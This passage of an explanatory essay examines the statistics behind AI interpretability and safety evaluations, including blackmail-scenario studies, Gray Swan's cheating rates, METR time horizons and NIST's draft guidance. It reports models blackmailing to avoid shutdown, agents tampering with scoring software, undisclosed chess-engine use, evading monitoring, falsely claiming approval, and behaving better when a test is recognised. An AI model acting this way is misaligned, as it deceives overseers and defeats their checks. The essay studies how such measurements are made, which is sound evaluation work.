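| 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.9 points | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 4 | 10 | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |

In the second row, ten times as many rollouts barely reduce the standard error for similar scenarios, while spreading the original number over 50 scenarios cuts it by more than three quarters. The number of scenarios usually limits how precise a general claim can be, and the number of traces limits the precision of a claim about one scenario. Macar and colleagues used 20 traces per model from a single blackmail scenario and acknowledge that their experiments mostly concern specific prompts. With one scenario, a researcher can't estimate how much scenarios differ, so any interval has to leave that variation out.

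A researcher with several scenarios can extend the hierarchical bootstrap to explanations by drawing scenarios, then traces within each scenario, then rollouts within each trace, and recomputing the whole explanation from each new dataset. The recomputation has to include every choice that depended on the data, such as the similarity cut-off for deciding whether an idea has returned, or the rule that picks which connections to keep. Méloux and colleagues point out that the selection rule can turn small fluctuations in the scores into large differences between circuits, and they reran the full search on every bootstrap dataset. If a researcher kept the original circuit and resampled only the prompts that test it, the interval would cover that circuit's accuracy but not the chance that other data would have produced a different circuit.

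### The noise floor of an estimated divergence

Bogdan et al. and Macar et al. measure a sentence's importance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of outcomes with and without it. Chance can make an estimated difference between two rates too high or too low, and averaging cancels these errors. But an estimated divergence is never below zero, so when the true value is zero, noise can only push the estimate up.

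Suppose a sentence has no effect. Then *n* rollouts with it and *m* rollouts without it come from the same distribution over *k* classes, with probabilities p_i. If a_i and b_i are the observed shares of class *i*, the estimated divergence is approximately

½ Σ_i (a_i − b_i)² / p_i.

The average of (a_i − b_i)² is p_i(1 − p_i)(1/n + 1/m), because the variances of the two shares add. Dividing by p_i and summing over the classes leaves Σ(1 − p_i), which is k − 1. The average estimate is therefore

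(k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m).

With six classes of response and 100 rollouts on each side, this noise floor is 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.05, and one estimate in 20 exceeds 0.11. For a model that blackmails half the time, a real shift of 16 percentage points would also give a divergence of about 0.05.

An ordinary bootstrap can't detect the problem, because every bootstrap dataset adds the same kind of noise again. When the true divergence is zero, the bootstrap estimates average about 0.10, and the interval almost always excludes zero.

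The floor also rises as the number of usable rollouts falls. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten of the resampled sentences differ in meaning from the original. With ten rollouts in one group and 100 in the other, the floor is 0.275. Differences in the floor could distort comparisons between kinds of sentence. Plans were harder to remove from the blackmail traces than statements about survival, so plans may have had fewer rollouts in which the idea never returned. If so, noise alone would make plans look more important unless the researchers evened out the numbers.

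### Where 0.001 to 0.003 could come from

Macar and colleagues report a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003 for self-preservation sentences, 17 to 50 times below the noise floor. With 100 rollouts in each of the two sets being compared and all six classes in regular use, a single estimate would be 0.003 or less in only about 1 of 400 comparisons. An average of such estimates is very unlikely to be that low. The paper's text does not include a confidence interval for the figure or a rule for combining or smoothing the counts.

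Some adjustment was probably necessary, because the divergence is infinite if a class of response appears without the sentence but never with it. This can easily happen with six classes and 100 rollouts. One remedy is smoothing, which adds a few imaginary rollouts to every class. But if the six classes are equally common, adding one per class lowers the floor only from 0.050 to about 0.045. Lowering it to 0.003 would take about 51 per class, or three times as many imaginary rollouts as real ones.

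It is more plausible that the researchers pooled the rollouts from many sentences before computing the divergence. Pooling just 17 sentences would give about 1,700 rollouts on each side and a floor of 0.003, and pooling 50 would give 5,000 rollouts and a floor of 0.001. But pooling lets opposite effects cancel. If statements about survival raised the blackmail rate by 20 points in half of the traces and lowered it by 20 points in the other half, the pooled divergence could be zero.

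The outcome may also have been settled already at many positions. If all rollouts on both sides end in explicit blackmail, the estimated divergence is zero. An average of 0.003 could come from a divergence of zero at 94% of positions and a divergence at the floor at the other 6%. Bogdan and colleagues excluded sentences after the point where the model gave the same answer in more than 98% of rollouts. Without such a rule, an average may be low partly because the sentences came too late to matter.

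Whichever of these explanations is right, a permutation test would show whether the reported value can be distinguished from noise. The researcher shuffles the labels "with" and "without" among the rollouts of each sentence, recalculates the value, and repeats this many times. If shuffled data also give about 0.002, the reported value is indistinguishable from noise. If they give 0.0001, the effect is real but small. Macar and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can check how it combines the counts.

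### Showing that an effect is small

Macar and colleagues describe the effect of self-preservation sentences with varying strength. In their discussion, they report no evidence of an outsized effect. They call the effect "unusually small" in the abstract for ICLR 2026, where they presented the work, and negligible in the paper's introduction. In their slides, they say that self-preservation sentences had the lowest importance. Showing that the effect is the lowest requires a confidence interval for the difference between kinds of sentence, while showing that it is negligible requires an upper bound on the effect itself.

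A non-significant result does not put an upper bound on an effect. Suppose a study with the design in the first row of the table above finds that statements about survival raise the blackmail rate by 1 point. With a standard error of 3.7 points and only 20 traces, the 95% interval runs from −6.8 to 8.8 points. The result is not significant, but the data are compatible with a rise of 8 points. A smaller study would have a wider interval and be even less likely to find a significant effect, so if non-significance counted as evidence of no effect, researchers could obtain that evidence more easily by collecting less data.

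An equivalence test assumes that the effect is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 points in either direction. The test passes if it rejects both the claim that the effect is 5 points or more and the claim that it is −5 points or less, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. In the example, the interval runs from −5.4 to 7.4, so the test fails. More rollouts from the same 20 traces would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between traces. Spreading the same number of rollouts over 200 traces would give an interval of −2.1 to 4.1, so the test would pass for this scenario.

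The margin should depend on the behaviour. A margin of 5 percentage points may be reasonable when a model blackmails half the time, but if the model does so once in 1,000 runs, an increase of 5 points would make blackmail 51 times as common.

By this standard, the blackmail study provides suggestive but incomplete evidence that there is no important effect. If the low divergences come from pooling thousands of rollouts, a large average effect in these traces is unlikely. The insertion experiments also found almost no effect. But a divergence of 0.003 can correspond to a shift of about 4 percentage points. The study included only traces that had ended in blackmail, so the estimate doesn't cover traces in which the model mentions survival and then accepts the shutdown. Claiming that there is no important effect would require a stated margin and an interval that treats traces, and preferably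 scenarios, as the independent units.

### The most important sentence of several hundred

Researchers often examine every sentence in a trace and report the one with the largest effect. The average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' study has 144 sentences. Even if none of them had any effect, the highest estimated divergence would average about 0.17 with six classes and 100 rollouts on each side. With 400 sentences, it would average about 0.20. For a model that blackmails half the time, a divergence of 0.17 corresponds to a shift of nearly 30 percentage points in that rate.

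Connections in a circuit have the same problem on a larger scale. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. Even if none mattered, about 1,600 would pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance. The 1% with the largest scores would lie an average of 2.9 standard errors from zero, but the scores of those same connections would average zero on new data.

The simplest remedy is to use fresh samples, as with the best-scoring prompt. A researcher could screen every sentence with 100 rollouts, then draw 1,000 new rollouts for the top five. The noise floor still applies to the new estimates if they are divergences. To support a claim about a kind of sentence, the researcher should also sample new traces, because new rollouts from an old trace can only confirm an effect in that trace.

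A researcher who can't collect more data can raise the threshold. With the Bonferroni correction for 144 sentences, a divergence has to exceed about 0.23 instead of 0.11. For the 32,491 connections, a score has to be at least 4.8 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96.

Selection can also affect comparisons between methods. Macar and colleagues compared the effects of inserting handwritten and resampled sentences at the five positions in each trace that had seemed most important. Resampled sentences had larger effects both there and at random positions, so the choice of positions does not explain the difference.

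### Comparisons with nothing

A measured effect is easier to judge when compared with the effect in a case where the explanation should fail. Bogdan and colleagues identified "receiver heads", attention heads that focus strongly on a few earlier sentences, and disabled 512 of the model's 1,920 heads to test whether receiver heads matter for reasoning. Accuracy on 32 mathematics problems fell from 64.1% to 27.7%. When they instead disabled the same number of other heads in the same layers, chosen mostly at random, accuracy fell to 37.3%. Only 9.6 points of the 36-point drop are therefore specific to receiver heads. Both conditions used the same problems, and the reported test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 17 points for the difference between them.

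The hiring study accidentally includes such a comparison. Macar and colleagues list the phrases that most raised or lowered the chance of an interview for each of eight résumés. One phrase, "Okay, let's see", should have no effect, but it lowered the chance by 1.6 and 1.2 points on two résumés and raised it by 2.0 on a third. Effects of one or two points on a single résumé are therefore hard to distinguish from noise. That applies to "So maybe he's overqualified", which raised the chance by 1.0 to 1.3 points on four résumés, although the paper describes statements about overqualification as damaging.

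By contrast, some version of "the question is whether to interview" was among the five most favourable phrases for all eight résumés, with effects of up to 7.5 points. Each résumé had 32 clusters of sentences. If they were ranked at random, the chance that a given cluster would make the top five for all eight résumés is less than one in two million, so no reasonable correction for selection would remove this result.

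Methods that look inside a network can usefully be tested on a copy with random, untrained weights. If a method finds an equally convincing circuit there, its output is weak evidence about the trained network. Méloux and colleagues mention the danger of such "dead salmon" artefacts, named after a brain scan in which uncorrected tests found activity in a dead fish. Interpretability scores did not distinguish the autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a random GPT-2 from those trained on the real model, but recurrence across seeds did. For attributions, Conti and colleagues used random scores as the baseline for *k*-stability.

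Comparison with a random network tests only whether the method finds structure where there is none. To test whether the chosen connections are special, a researcher should compare them with random connections from the same layers of the trained network, as in the experiment with receiver heads.

### What Certified Circuits guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee instead of an interval. Their method works with any circuit search that selects components from a dataset, and has four steps:

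1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, run the search on what remains, and repeat this many times.
2. Use these runs to guess whether each component belongs in the circuit.
3. Test each guess on 1,000 new runs. The component passes if the test shows that more than a share τ of all possible runs would agree with the guess.
4. Leave out every component that fails the test.

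The third step accounts for selection by using fresh runs and a Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false certification at 0.1% or less.

The guarantee covers up to *r* changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example. With a deletion probability of *d*, all *r* changed examples disappear from a run with probability d^r, and the search then sees the same data as before. The share of runs that select a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − d^r. If it starts above τ, it stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − d^r) is at least 0.5. Solving for *r* gives the formula that Anani and colleagues use, rounded down:

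r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d.

They applied the method to GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG for the search and 100 prompts per task. The last column compares the certified circuit with an ordinary EAP-IG circuit. Both circuits got every answer right on new prompts of the same kind.

| Task | Deletion probability | τ | Changes covered | Average prompts left per run | Fewer connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
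| Names | 95% | 0.90 | 9 | 5 | 58% |
| Names, longer prompts | 99% | 0.85 | 42 | 1 | 38% |
| Years | 99% | 0.90 | 50 | 1 | 75% |

According to the theorem, the method would make the same decision about every certified component after *r* changes, but the proof shows only that each component would keep its majority. Suppose that τ is 0.95, the deletion probability is 60% and the search selects a connection in every run. Adding one example could then make the search drop the connection in every run that includes the example. Deletion removes the example from 60% of runs, so the connection's share would fall from 100% to 60%. The connection would keep its majority but fall below τ, so a new certification would leave it out. Components that failed the first test have no guarantee and could enter the circuit after a change.

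The guarantee also covers less than a confidence interval for similar prompts would. The 99.9% confidence accounts for chance in the deletions but not in the choice of the 100 prompts. Another team's dataset, or a paraphrased version of the same one, could differ in all 100 prompts, which is more changes than any of these certificates allow. The guarantee also doesn't cover a new model, a retrained model or new search settings.

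Heavy deletion also changes what the circuit represents. When each run keeps one prompt on average, the certified circuit contains the connections selected for nearly every tiny dataset, rather than those with the largest average effect over 100 prompts. The resulting circuit may be a useful core, given how much circuits depend on wording. But if deletions are independent, 37% of such runs keep no prompt, so the result also depends on how the software handles an empty dataset.

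Part of the reported advantage may come from selection, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of τ and deletion probability for each language task and reported the best. On longer prompts with added distractions, the certified circuit scored 91% and the ordinary one 85%. With 100 test prompts, the standard error of this 6-point difference would be 4.6 points if the scores were independent, and that doesn't account for picking the best of nine combinations.

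### Precise but unfaithful

An explanation with a narrow interval can be unfaithful, just as a stable one can, because taking more samples only gives a more precise estimate of whatever the method measures. In *Certified Circuits*, for example, Anani and colleagues built circuits for individual object classes, such as crocodiles, in the image network ResNet-101, and tested each circuit only on images of its own class. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs collected because they fool such networks, the full network recognised 7% of the objects and the certified circuits recognised 94%. Anani and colleagues take results like this as a sign that certification keeps the features that belong to the concept.

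However, the circuits explain the network poorly on these photographs. The network is nearly always wrong and the circuit is nearly always right, so they must disagree on at least 87% of the images. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100% on the crocodile test. The certificate would still be valid, because it concerns only which components the search selects.

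## How safety reports state uncertainty

A confidence interval in a safety report helps readers only if they know whether it reflects variation across the model's runs, the test scenarios, or both. Two prominent measurements from late 2026, Gray Swan's cheating rates and METR's time horizons, have intervals that don't account for important sources of error.

### Cheating rates from 25 scenarios

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the software that scores their work. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

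Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came last with 62.8%. The scenarios cover 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, for a total of at least 125 runs per model. Some scenarios probably have several variants, because no whole number of cheating runs out of 125 gives 4.1%.

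The tracker's front page lists the scores without intervals. For Opus 5.5, Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% but doesn't say which variation it covers. If it is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and two different calculations give roughly that figure. One treats the 125 runs as independent, which gives 1.8 points for a rate of 4.1% and describes only these 25 scenarios. The other treats each scenario as the unit, so it also applies to other scenarios of the same kind. It gives 1.7 points if the model cheated about 20% of the time in five scenarios and never in the other 20.

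### Which differences survive

If the models are compared only on these 25 scenarios, the only uncertainty that matters is the noise between runs. With at least 125 runs per model, the 7.2-point difference between Astra and Neon has a standard error of at most 2.6 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. Astra and Fable 5.2 differ by 3.3 points, with a standard error of up to 1.9, and Fable 5.2 and Neon differ by 3.9 points, with a standard error of up to 3.0. Those two differences might be chance, although more variants per scenario would make the standard errors smaller.

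A claim about similar scenarios is harder to support, because the standard error depends on how the cheating is spread across scenarios. The table compares two possibilities. In one, each model's cheating falls in as few scenarios as its score allows (one for Astra, two for Neon and practically one for Fable 5.2). In the other, it is spread evenly over ten scenarios. Both columns treat the models' scores as independent.

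| Models | Difference | Standard error, fewest scenarios | Standard error, ten scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra and Fable 5.2 | 3.3 points | 4.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Fable 5.2 and Neon | 3.9 points | 6.8 points | 2.2 points |
| Astra and Neon | 7.2 points | 5.6 points | 2.0 points |

In the first case, none of the three differences is statistically significant. In the second, Astra's leads over Fable 5.2 and Neon are significant, but Fable 5.2's lead over Neon is not. The difference between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is significant in both cases, since it is 62 points with a standard error of at most 9.7. The scores are therefore good evidence that some models cheat far more than others, but weak evidence for the exact order near the top.

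A paired comparison could be more precise, because all models presumably faced the same scenarios. But the sign-flipping test described earlier can't give a p-value below 0.05 unless the models differ on at least six scenarios. If scenarios in the same environment resemble each other, the environment is the better unit of analysis, and the models would have to differ in at least six of the 11 environments.

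A large number of attempts does not remove this problem. Gray Swan lists 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts for its public attack competition, a rate of 2.8%. If each attempt is treated as independent, the standard error is 0.007 percentage points. But the attempts came from 4,508 people, of whom only 1,179 succeeded at least once. Even if everyone made the same number of attempts and those 1,179 people were equally skilled, the standard error would be ten times as large when calculated across people instead of attempts.

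### METR's time horizons

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. In terms of the human time *t*, the curve is

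P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half.

The March 2025 paper that introduced time horizons computed its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples task families, tasks within each family, and runs of each task. The intervals therefore reflect variation between tasks as well as noise between runs, which is necessary for a claim about similar tasks.

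METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, two thirds of the variance would be data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks. Running each task six times instead of once would then reduce the variance by 28%, and no number of runs could reduce it by more than 33%.

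Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to build and time. *How to game the METR plot* points out that at one stage only 14 tasks were in the relevant range of lengths, so one or two extra successes could raise the horizon considerably. Suppose a model's success rate falls from 50% to 35% when the task length doubles. If its horizon depended on those 14 tasks alone, one extra success would lengthen it by nearly 40%, and two by more than 90%. The effect on METR's estimate is smaller because METR also fits the curve to all the other tasks.

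METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### What the bootstrap leaves out

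METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from only a few people's successful attempts or from an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the intervals widened by 14%. Since variances add, the human times contributed roughly 30% as much variance as all the sources METR had already included.

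A systematic error would matter more. If the people who set the times were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of ten hours could then be anywhere from 4.3 to 23 hours. Counting the failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate. METR's trend is therefore better established than any single horizon. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could distort the trend too, but this hasn't been tested.

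Redrawing tasks also doesn't test the assumed shape of the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a flexible curve. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks of 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily at most other lengths. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better.

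Uncertainty intervals also don't account for ordinary mistakes. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical fitting error that had affected its measurements. METR published its analysis code and data, which makes such mistakes easier for outsiders to find.

### What NIST's draft asks evaluators to disclose

NIST's draft AI 800-2 proposes voluntary practices for testing language models on automated benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through its recommendations. The draft asks evaluators to

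- document the settings of the test, including the number of trials per question,
- quantify the uncertainty, which can come from sampling the model's answers and from the choice of questions,
- consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and
- qualify their claims.

It also suggests releasing transcripts as an emerging practice and warns that an analysis may not account for prompt format or the conditions in which an agent works.

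If Gray Swan had published these details with its results, readers could tell which of the two calculations produced the interval for Opus 5.5. Results for individual scenarios would also allow the paired comparison between models. However, publishing them could reveal the scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that they don't end up in training data. For similar cases, NIST suggests that evaluators share data on a representative subset of tasks or, if they can't publish any transcripts, describe the configurations and how they checked the transcripts for cheating.

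The Princeton researchers object mainly that the draft treats the number of trials per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and use five per task themselves. In their study of 14 frontier models, the same agent often got different results on the same task under identical conditions. If each task is run only once, the average score can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks, like Model B in the first section, from one that doesn't, like Model A. This distinction matters to developers because a fixed list of failures is much easier to work on.

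Their objection is right for claims about reliability. If two agents both have an average success rate of 70%, one like Model A succeeds in all five runs on only 17% of tasks, while one like Model B does so on 70%. The objection is weaker when the aim is a precise average, because a tester with a fixed budget usually gains more precision from running new tasks than from repeating old ones.

Princeton University also recommends reporting the worst outcomes and how severe they were. An agent that formats a file wrongly and one that deletes a production database can have the same failure rate, and an interval around that rate would not show the difference.

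### Test prompts and real use

More test runs narrow the interval around a benchmark's score, even if its prompts don't resemble what users ask. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. Debug testing looks for failures so that developers can fix them, and deliberately favours difficult or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail in ordinary use, so its cases have to match that use.

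Zhao illustrates the difference with a classic study of nine IBM software products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. The number of failures discovered can therefore make a system look more or less reliable than it is.

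Some researchers measure behaviour in real use instead. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% a severe case of misrepresenting success, such as falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved a change. If the sessions were independent, the standard error of each rate would be 0.15 percentage points, but sessions from the same user or project resemble each other. The sessions also came from one public dataset and the traffic of Zhang's organisation, Transluce, so other companies' agents may misbehave more or less often.

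High test scores may not carry over to real work either. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own operations, and none met its standard for employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's capability index.

### Recognised tests and disputed cheating

If a model recognises a test and behaves better in it, its score has an error that more runs can't remove. If the model recognises a share *w* of the scenarios and never cheats in those, but cheats at a rate *p* in the others, its expected score is (1 − w)p. A score of 0.8% could come from a model that never recognises a test and cheats 0.8% of the time, or from one that recognises 90% of the scenarios and cheats 8% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test. The score alone can't distinguish the two, and the interval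 around it would be much the same for both. Real sessions like Zhang's help because they contain no test to recognise.

The tester also has to decide which runs count as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra was asked to show its ability at chess. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final output. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what a player can work out through its own thinking, Astra did not use the engine in any of five runs.

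The Wilson intervals are 84% to 100% for the first prompt and 0% to 43% for the second, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Astra may have thought the engine was part of its ability, in which case the first prompt's results reflect a misunderstanding. Or the definition may have worked as a prohibition, and the model takes shortcuts unless clearly forbidden to. Either way, "Astra cheats at chess" is too vague to have a single rate.

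Detection of cheating can fail even when cheating is clearly defined. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that testers usually rely on human inspection or language model judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds shortcuts into the tasks so that software can detect when a model uses them. This removes most of the judge's error for the planted shortcuts, but a model may also find others. METR flags suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several people then review them. The review reduces false alarms but can't catch cheating in runs that were not flagged.

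### New versions and different users

A measured failure rate applies only to the version of the system that was tested. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, according to Faisal. Even a narrow interval for the older model would have been a poor predictor of the newer model's rate. A service can also change while the model's name stays the same. Zhao counts the model's weights, system prompt, decoding settings, document retrieval, filters and routing as parts of the tested configuration. A report should therefore name the version tested and the changes that would require a new test.

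Two people who use exactly the same version can still face different failure rates, because they ask for different things. Zhao takes the relevant quantity from traditional software engineering:

failure rate for a user = Σ_x (share of the user's requests that are of kind x) × (failure rate on x).

In one example from Zhao's article, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were like the first set and the rest like the second, the model would get 87.3% right. With the opposite mix, it would get 58.8% right. Both figures are correct, and a larger test would only make each more precise. If evaluators publish separate results for each kind of request, and not just an overall average, users can weight the results to match their own requests.

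Users can also word the same request differently and may disagree about which answers are acceptable. Zhao proposes an agenda for measuring this variation rather than a tested method. Zhao also stresses that a claim about reliability doesn't replace separate arguments about safety and security.

### One claim rewritten

Faisal writes that Astra "gamed the system in just 0.8% of scenarios". That can't be literally true, since 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of a scenario. The percentage refers to runs, averaged over scenarios. The result for Opus 5.5, for which Faisal also gives an interval, could read like this:

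> Claude Opus 5.5, in configuration C, cheated in 4.1% of runs according to judge J. This figure, published in December 2026, is an average over 25 private Gray Swan scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. The 95% interval is 1.2% to 7.8% and covers variation V.

The letters stand for details the publisher has to supply. C is the exact model version, with its system prompt, tools, and temperature or reasoning settings. J is the person, model or software rule that labels a run as cheating, together with its known error rates. V is either "new runs of these scenarios" or "new scenarios of the same kind". With the first wording, the interval can support a comparison on Gray Swan's test. Only the second allows a conclusion about other scenarios, and neither shows how often the model cheats on a particular company's tasks.

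A claim about deployment must also specify a population of users. In Zhao's hypothetical example, the operator of a customer support system accepts a named version for conversations about one billing dispute only if the upper 95% bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. The claim applies to customers with a stated pattern of use, for a limited period and within stated limits on changes to the system. If the conversations are independent, representative and correctly judged, the operator needs 119 conversations if none has a serious failure, or 188 if one does.
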